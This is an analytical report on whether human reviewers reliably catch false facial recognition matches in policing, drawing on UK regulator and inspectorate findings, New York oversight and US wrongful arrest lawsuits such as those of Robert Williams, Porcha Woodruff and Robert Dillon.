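The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". It accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but put this down to luck more than design. Someone would have to trace false matches through to their consequences to find such evidence, so its absence does not show that no one was harmed.

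The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not heard about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney says the ICO learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police chiefs had known since September 2024, so for more than a year the people relying on the human check did not tell the regulator how much bias it had to correct for.

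The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to inspect the use of these searches, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator. The request was sensible, but the assurance about training and procedures came out before anyone had inspected them.

### Investigators who took a lead for evidence

In November 2026, HMICFRS reported on its inspection of police forces and the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime. The inspection examined how people use search results, a question the laboratory had left out.

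The inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. Somebody therefore had to decide whether any of the faces was the right one in roughly 216,000 searches. The 74% figure reflects the reviewers' workload but doesn't measure their accuracy, since a search that returns only the wrong people counts the same as one that finds the suspect.

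Inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence. They also found cases in which officers relied too heavily on a potential match without making enough other checks. These findings contradict the Home Office's statement a year earlier that investigators "always" look for corroboration before they make a decision.

This misunderstanding can undo a safeguard even when every operator does a good job. An operator may pass on a fairly convincing candidate, assuming that the investigator will look for other evidence. If the investigator assumes that the operator has already established who the person is, nobody looks for that evidence, even though two people have nominally reviewed the match.

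The inspectors' finding shows that the check sometimes fails, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because "some investigators" could mean a handful or a large minority. Even if investigators over-relied on a match in only 1% of the searches that returned one, that would be more than 2,000 cases a year.

The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. This increases the risk of mistaken identity, though it is usually treated as a privacy problem. A search can return only people who are on file, so deleting a person's photograph protects them from future false matches, however careless the reviewer.

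### What the data protection audits covered

The ICO approached the same subject through data protection law. It first audited South Wales Police and Gwent Police, and published that audit in August 2025. Keaney wrote in ICO (2025) that such audits look at a force's governance and do not assess the technology in detail. According to Computer Weekly, the regulator agreed the scope with the two forces beforehand. An audit like this can establish who is responsible for a system and whether staff have been trained, but it is not designed to establish whether a trained operator can tell two similar men apart.

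The next two audits concerned different uses. In Leicestershire, the ICO examined retrospective searches because the force was not using live recognition. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) explains that Essex Police had paused its live deployments before the auditors arrived, after the force identified possible problems with accuracy and bias. The pause is one of the more encouraging episodes in these audits because the force looked for errors in its own system and stopped using it when it found signs of them, rather than taking the easier step of reminding operators to be careful.

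Leicestershire's police force began trialling face recognition in 2015, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports that the ICO still had to recommend that the force's face recognition policy cover its searches of the national database. The ICO also recommended technical training for the force's data protection and privacy staff. If those staff don't understand how a search works, they are unlikely to notice that a threshold is too low or that an operator approves nearly everything.

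The ICO summarised its findings in August 2026, after auditing five police forces. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists the areas that needed improvement, including senior oversight, training, staff's understanding of their roles, record-keeping, the sources and retention of images, and checks on accuracy and bias. The forces met the expected standards in some areas, but the ICO called compliance "inconsistent overall".

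The ICO examined only five of the 43 forces in England and Wales, and nothing suggests that it chose them at random, so we can't use the results to estimate what proportion of forces have these problems. But the inspectorate, working separately and with different methods, also found staff who misunderstood their part in the process, which makes the problem hard to blame on one badly run unit.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* that compliance was better for live than for retrospective recognition. This is perhaps surprising, since police have searched the national database by face since 2013 and many forces are new to live cameras. A likely reason is that live deployments are more visible. They need a senior officer's written authority and take place in front of the public, often with campaigners watching. An officer searches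 the database at a desk, and the person wrongly identified may never hear of it. If so, oversight is weakest for retrospective searches, which are the most numerous and the hardest for the people affected to object to.

The ICO made 107 recommendations to the five forces, which accepted all of them in full or in part. The recommendations mix legal requirements with best practice, and a force that accepts one has only promised to act. Carrying out all 107 would not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. A force could appoint a senior officer, rewrite its policy and train all its staff, and its reviewers might still approve as many look-alikes as before. The short courses that Towler, Kemp and colleagues tested mostly had no effect on accuracy.

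### New York's inspector general

In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general for New York City's police, part of the city's Department of Investigation, to investigate. Its letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), covered the wrongful arrest of Trevis Williams, among other matters.

On 17 November 2026, the inspector general reported on the NYPD's compliance with the POST Act, a 2020 city law that requires the police to publish policies on the surveillance technology they use. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the office concluded that the department largely complies but has weaknesses in its face recognition procedures, with gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping.

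Both conclusions can be true because the law is mainly about disclosure. A department can comply by publishing an accurate description of a procedure that its staff don't always follow. New York's written procedure looks strong, but checking whether a supervisor actually looked at a particular match requires the record of that search, and the office found gaps in the records, among other problems.

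An outsider also can't tell from a missing record whether the supervisor skipped the review or studied the faces carefully and forgot to sign. A detective who relied on the match may not know either.

The police department said that it was reviewing the report. By the end of 2025, it had responded to 275 recommendations tracked in the annual report of the inspector general's office (OIG-NYPD). It had fully implemented 159 (58%), partly implemented or accepted in principle another 53, and rejected 47. On that record, the new recommendations have a reasonable chance of taking effect, but a considerably lower one than the near-universal acceptance in Britain might suggest. New York's implementation rate is also not directly comparable with the ICO's figure, which measures how many recommendations the police agreed to.

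### A review that took place and a review that worked

Most of these inquiries could establish, at best, that a check took place, from evidence such as a signature, a training certificate or a log entry. Showing that the check caught errors requires knowing which matches were wrong and what the reviewer did with them.

Suppose two police forces each review 1,000 possible matches, of which 900 are correct and 100 are false. The figures are invented.

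| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with two signatures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matches rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Correct matches approved | 870 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| False matches approved | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Force A's reviewers stopped 70 false matches. Force B's reviewers rejected a tenth of all matches, whether correct or false, which is no better than rejecting matches at random. As a result, three times as many innocent people become suspects in Force B as in Force A. An auditor who sees only the first two rows would rate both forces equally, because both have complete records and 100 cases in which staff overruled the software.

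The first kind of proof still matters. If a third of reviews never happened, there would be little point in measuring how good the reviewers are, and the inspectors' finding about investigators who misunderstood a match is alarming even without statistics. But a government that says trained staff protect the public from a biased algorithm needs the kind of evidence in the last row of the table, and so far it has offered only the kind in the first row.

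The same gap affects reviews of whether the technology is useful. Unless a force knows how many searches led to the right person, it can't know how many led to the wrong one. In Scotland, a joint review of retrospective searches recommended that the police collect better data on how effective the technology is and analyse the training needs of its regular users, according to FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*.

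### The records that would settle it

Forces would first need to record rejections as fully as approvals. For each search, the record should contain the threshold, the candidates returned, which one the operator chose, if any, and why. It should also show whether the operator had seen the score before deciding, and whether anyone repeated the search at a lower threshold after it returned nothing. If the repeat search isn't recorded as such, the original "no match" can disappear from the file when the second search produces a suspect.

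Records need a separate entry for cases where one person overrides another. An investigator may reject a match that an operator approved, or a supervisor may reinstate one that an operator rejected. In the London trials, street officers overruled decisions not to stop someone but never decisions to stop them. Fussey and Murray could see this only because they were present and recorded both kinds of decision, which a total count of disagreements would not have distinguished.

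Third, the record should show whether later evidence, such as an alibi, fingerprints or phone records, supported or contradicted the match. A conviction does not always confirm that the match was correct, because the main evidence may have been a witness who picked the same look-alike from a line-up. The record should therefore identify which evidence was independent of the face and whether the police obtained it before or after the arrest.

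Police do not follow up rejected matches, so a force will hardly ever learn from later outcomes that an operator wrongly dismissed a suspect. It could look for these errors by sending a random sample of rejections to forensic examiners who don't know the first decision. The examiners will make some mistakes too, but comparing their answers with the operators' would at least reveal an operator who rejects at random.

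Live deployments have an advantage here, because officers can check the identity of the person in front of them. But there may be no errors to record. Over three days in November 2025, the system at the port of Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts, according to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, so the deployment provides no evidence about the reviewers. As the software improves, more deployments will raise no alerts, and a force could wait years for enough real errors to judge its staff.

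A supervisor can avoid the wait by planting test cases in an operator's ordinary work, as the EDPS suggests. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The tests should also include genuine matches, or an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The supervisor has to stop planted matches before they reach an investigator.

The false matches should come from the same software and database that the operators use, because randomly paired strangers would be too easy to tell apart. The National Physical Laboratory has shown how to produce them. When it searched for volunteers who were not on file, roughly 100 searches returned a false match at a threshold of 0.80, and about 500 did at 0.75. If the volunteers agreed, the laboratory could show those results to trained police operators and measure how many they reject. The operators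 would probably do better than in real cases, because the volunteers' pictures were sharper than most frames from a shop camera, but the exercise would still be the first direct test of the safeguard that the Home Office relied on in its reply.

A few tests per person would not be enough. If an operator rejects all of *n* planted false matches, the highest rate of wrong approvals that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

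**1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

An operator who rejects every look-alike in 20 tests could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 tests, that upper limit falls to 3%. To reliably detect that operators approve 30% of false matches for Black women but 20% for white men, a force would need about 300 tests for each group. A single force would find this hard, but British police as a whole would have more than 2,000 results a year if they added one test for every hundred searches that return a possible match.

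Investigators are harder to test in this way because nobody can plant an innocent person in a real investigation to see whether a detective arrests them. Inspectors could instead read a random sample of closed cases and record what evidence, besides the face match, the investigator had at the time of the arrest. They could then estimate the percentage of arrests based on a face match alone.

Someone also has to require these audits. The UK government plans a new oversight body for police biometrics. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, it would build on the work that the Forensic Science Regulator and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner already do. At little extra cost, the new body could ask for reviewers' results on the same images used in the planned bias tests of the software.

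The one real objection to better records is that they contain information about innocent people. A full log of rejected candidates links thousands of them to crimes they had nothing to do with, and both the ICO and the inspectorate have criticised forces for keeping images too long. Much of the conflict with privacy is avoidable, because a force can measure its reviewers using only the decision, the score, the outcome and perhaps the person's sex, age and ethnicity. It does not need to keep a name or a face once somebody has checked the result. Forces can use volunteers for the planted cases.

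## Wrongful arrests after a person approved the match

Lawsuits over wrongful arrests sometimes show what happens after a reviewer approves a false match, which audits seldom do. The person suing wants to know who looked at the match, what else they knew and why they went ahead. Nearly all the well-documented cases are American. In most, nobody disputes that the police arrested the wrong person, but the details often come from that person's lawyers, and no court has yet tested them.

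### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a face search with a still from the shop's camera, and the software ranked an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams ninth among its candidates. An examiner chose it as a lead. Detroit detectives then put the photograph in a six-photo line-up.

Police showed the line-up to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the video the still came from, but she picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him at home in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for about thirty hours, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a Florida man's lawsuit, which lists earlier wrongful arrests.

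Williams held the still next to his face to show the detectives that it was of somebody else. He had also posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft, but the police arrested him without asking where he had been that day. The county prosecutor dropped the case and apologised, so the mistake is not in dispute.

An examiner, a detective and a contractor all took part in approving the match, and all three relied on the same poor video and old photograph.

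### Why the witness agrees with the software

A line-up may add little evidence to a face match, because the software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit. The problem is worse because, as the *First Amended Complaint* points out, police choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect, not the culprit. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up.

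Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and pick someone 50% of the time when the culprit is not in the line-up. If all six people look equally like the culprit, witnesses pick an innocent suspect about 8% of the time, a sixth of 50%. If a witness picks the suspect, the odds of guilt then rise by a factor of about 7. In the earlier example of a retrospective search, 56% of leads were right, and such a pick would raise the chance that a lead is right to 90%.

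| How often witnesses pick an innocent suspect | Odds multiplied by | Leads right after a pick |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (he looks no more like the culprit than the others) | 7.2 | 90% |
| 25% (he attracts half of the mistaken picks) | 2.4 | 76% |
| 60% (witnesses can't tell him from the culprit) | 1 | 56% |

Every row of the table looks the same to the detective, who hears a witness say "that's him" and may be more confident than the evidence allows. A witness who knows the culprit only from the video is probably near the bottom of the table, since she is only comparing the same faces the software compared.

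The police could take the other photographs from further down the software's candidate list. Those people would also resemble the culprit, so an innocent suspect would stand out less. But a close look-alike could still fool an honest witness.

### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. The best-known rule bans arrests based only on a match and a line-up. The police also may not hold a line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime, so a witness's identification can no longer be the first evidence beyond the match.

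The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The audit is unusual because it can find mistakes nobody has complained about. Indiana also bars arrests based only on a match followed by a line-up, according to the *First Amended Complaint*.

### Trevis Williams and the second search

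In early 2025 a New York detective investigating a case of public lewdness in Manhattan sent a surveillance video to the police department's Facial Identification Section, which found no match. A few hours later she filed a report with a possible match. According to the Legal Aid Society, which represented the man, police records show that the match came from a different team, the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division.

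Police arrested the candidate, Trevis Williams, in April 2025 after an identification procedure that his lawyers call unduly suggestive, and held him for two days. Williams told CBS New York that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall, while the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. His lawyer told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence offered evidence that Williams had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

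The arrest, the dismissal and the difference in height are the best-established parts of this account. The description of the two searches comes from his lawyers' reading of police records. The lawyers do not know how the second unit found a candidate, and it may have altered the image or searched other photographs.

If their reading is correct, the specialist reviewers gave the police no reason to suspect Williams, and the police used the result of another unit's search instead of the reviewers' answer. A detective who can request another search after "no match", but has no reason to do so after a match, will collect more suspects and more mistakes. The Legal Aid Society's letter describes a similar workaround in another case, in which a city fire marshal ran a search for a police detective. A judge said the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not".

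Williams's height differed by eight inches from the victim's description, which was already part of the case. A face search can't use height, so it was worth checking separately. Anyone who compared the description with Williams before the arrest could have noticed the difference, even without being good at comparing faces.

### A Tennessee woman and a bank fraud in Fargo

In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, who were investigating bank fraud. She spent six months in jail and is suing for $10 million (Charles, 2026, *Tennessee Woman Sues For $10M After False AI Facial Recognition Match*).

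Another agency gave the Fargo police the mistaken match, and a detective used it to get a nationwide warrant, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a software vendor's summary of press coverage. The detective was therefore reviewing another organisation's conclusion. The officers who made the arrest in Tennessee were enforcing a court's order and had no reason to compare the faces again.

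Local news outlets in North Dakota reported that bank records placed Lipps in Tennessee around the time of the frauds. Derecho Artificial's *Justicia automatizada y la erosión de la causa probable*, a Spanish legal analysis of the case, criticises the police for failing to check her alibi. Bank records take time to obtain, but the investigators had months to get them while she was in jail.

The Fargo police deny that they broke the law. They can admit that the match was wrong and still maintain this, because American law allows for honest mistakes if the police had probable cause. The court will have to decide whether a match from another agency, together with whatever the detective did to check it, gave the police probable cause.

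### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the ruling in Kentucky

A federal judge in Kentucky has already considered a similar question. In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition, although under the department's policy a match was only a lead.

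In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages suits unless they violated a clearly established right.

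At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Meredith has therefore not found that Kilmer relied on the software alone, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have produced their evidence. Meredith's ruling treats corroboration as a constitutional requirement as well as a department's internal rule. Other courts do not have to follow it, but lawyers elsewhere can cite it.

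Review by the judge who issued the arrest warrant was another human check that failed. A judge who reads a detective's summary can't correct an error that isn't apparent from it. Meredith saw "good reason" to think there would have been no warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling leaves open what counts as corroboration, and Porcha Woodruff's case shows why that matters. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and held her for ten hours. A face search had produced her photograph, and the victim then picked it from a line-up. In August 2025 another federal judge, Judith Levy, dismissed her suit against the officer who prepared the warrant. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Levy reasoned that Woodruff had not shown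 a lack of probable cause, and that the officer did not immediately know of evidence that would have ruled her out.

Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons", and Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. The two decisions are consistent, since the officer in Woodruff's case had a witness and the officer in Osorio's allegedly had only the match. But a detective reading both might conclude that a line-up is enough to make an arrest lawful, even though it may add almost no evidence when software chose the suspect.

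### The Jacksonville cases

Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, filed the lawsuit whose complaint lists the earlier arrests. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Dillon alleges the following sequence in the *First Amended Complaint*, and no court has yet ruled on it.

An officer photographed a computer screen playing the restaurant's surveillance video. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search, probably with those photographs, and told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that it showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. O'Connell called Dillon and said he was looking at Dillon's old police photograph and the video, and was convinced. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his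 nose.

The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had not seen the whole encounter, but she knew the culprit as a regular customer. Dillon lives five hours away, so he was unlikely to be a regular there. O'Connell also asked for licence plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county during the three days around the incident.

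According to Dillon, O'Connell's warrant application included the 93% figure and the line-up but left out the plate records, the distance, the regular visits and the phone call. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. If Dillon's account is right, O'Connell looked for independent evidence but withheld it when it suggested Dillon was innocent. A rule requiring officers to investigate further would not have prevented this unless it also required them to disclose what they found.

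The sheriff's office has been involved in other wrongful arrests. In a car theft case, it arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, after a false match and a photo line-up. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man she calls Nick, whose wrongful arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter. She concluded that the justice system failed Nick at nearly every step.

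Distance should have raised doubts in several of these cases. ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* describes an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a Louisiana warrant, though he had never been to Louisiana. Witnesses usually name someone with some connection to the place, but a search of a large database can return anyone in it, so investigators have more reason to ask how the suspect got there.

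### Four fingerprint examiners and Brandon Mayfield

Better-trained reviewers can fail in the same way. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a copy to the FBI, whose software returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer and army veteran. An FBI examiner declared a match, a second examiner verified it, and the head of their unit agreed.

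In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend its conclusion. The FBI had found no record that Mayfield had recently travelled abroad, and suggested that he might have used a false name. Agents arrested him on 6 May. A fourth examiner, whom the court appointed for the defence, also confirmed the match on the same day that Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI released Mayfield after two weeks and apologised, and the government later paid him $2 million.

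The Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, and that searching millions of prints makes finding such a pair more likely. After seeing real similarities, the examiners began to find details in the blurred Madrid print that they had first noticed in Mayfield's clear one. The second examiner also knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The inspector general concluded that Mayfield's religion did not cause the original mistake, because the examiners did not know he was Muslim. But his faith and his past work for a man convicted in a terrorism case probably made the FBI slower to reconsider.

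When Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of four face examiners who had worked independently, the combined result was typically perfect. In the Mayfield case, the four fingerprint examiners worked one after another, and the later ones knew what the earlier ones had decided. The Spanish police provided the best check when they disagreed with the match, but the FBI treated this disagreement as a problem to explain.

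### Why nobody knows how common this is

The known arrests can't show how often reviewers fail. When a reviewer rejects a look-alike, no arrest or lawsuit follows, so a list of wrongful arrests contains only the failures. The reviewers in those cases may have been typical or far worse than most.

These wrongful arrests are hard to count. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number in recent years at more than a dozen. Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in the United States by July, more than half of which involved a photo line-up. But their complaint does not name Osorio, and it names only one New York case, whereas the Legal Aid Society has seen seven there in five years. Lists also differ in what they include. Fan (2025), for example, begins a law review article with the case of Harvey Murphy. A company's software, not a police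 search, had matched him to an armed robber.

The cases that become public probably involve people who could prove their innocence. Someone who was home alone on the night of the crime may plead guilty to a minor charge and never learn that police got their name from face recognition software. Willie Lynch was convicted after police in Jacksonville used a face search to investigate a $50 drug sale in 2015. The software's confidence in the match was low, but an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history. Lynch said the match was false, and the courts did not give him the material he wanted to challenge it. The identification may have been right or wrong, so his case isn't included in counts of proven mistakes.

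Nobody publishes the number of arrests in the United States that followed a face match, so we can't calculate what share of them were wrongful. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of 1,000 such arrests, but 0.015% of 100,000.

The cases are more useful for finding out which checks might have worked. According to CaraComp, the Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests and found that police had skipped at least one basic step in each. If the checks were useless, we would expect to find some wrongful arrests in which police had done all of them. But the eight cases don't show that police usually skip these steps, because cases in which a check cleared the suspect would not be among them.

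### The reply that officers ignored the policy

Police chiefs have often blamed these mistakes on bad detective work, as one Detroit chief did in Robert Williams's case and his successor did in Woodruff's. On this view, the policies were sound, and the officers should have treated the match as a lead. Critics of the police describe the facts similarly. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites the Post's finding that officers routinely ignore protocol and arrest the most likely match. According to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), Jacksonville police treated candidates as probable cause.

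The reply is partly right, since a false match does not inevitably lead to an arrest. A phone call, a look at a bank statement or a question about someone's height could have prevented several of these arrests, and none of those checks requires better software.

A reviewer who misses the software's mistake because he ignored the policy has still failed as a safeguard, and the next suspect depends on the next officer being more careful. Attributing the failure to a policy violation therefore does not show that human review is reliable.

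Some of the policies also required very little. The Jacksonville Beach order required any action to rest on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the software's results. But according to the *First Amended Complaint*, it did not specify what evidence an officer needed before applying for a warrant or arranging a line-up. An officer who looks at two photographs and feels convinced has arguably made his own determination. By Dillon's account, O'Connell did this and also arranged a line-up, so he could claim to have followed the order's wording.

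This defence explains Mayfield's case even less well. The FBI examiners used an established procedure that included a second examiner, and they had plenty of time and far more training than a patrol officer. Stricter compliance might have helped, but the procedure itself let the second examiner know the first one's answer.

Detroit's settlement is a more convincing response because it specifies what officers must have before they proceed, and a supervisor can check the file for it. The settlement also gave a court the power to enforce it for four years. Even so, a few years without a reported wrongful arrest in Detroit would be only modest evidence that the rules work, because such arrests can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest did not make the news until April 2026.
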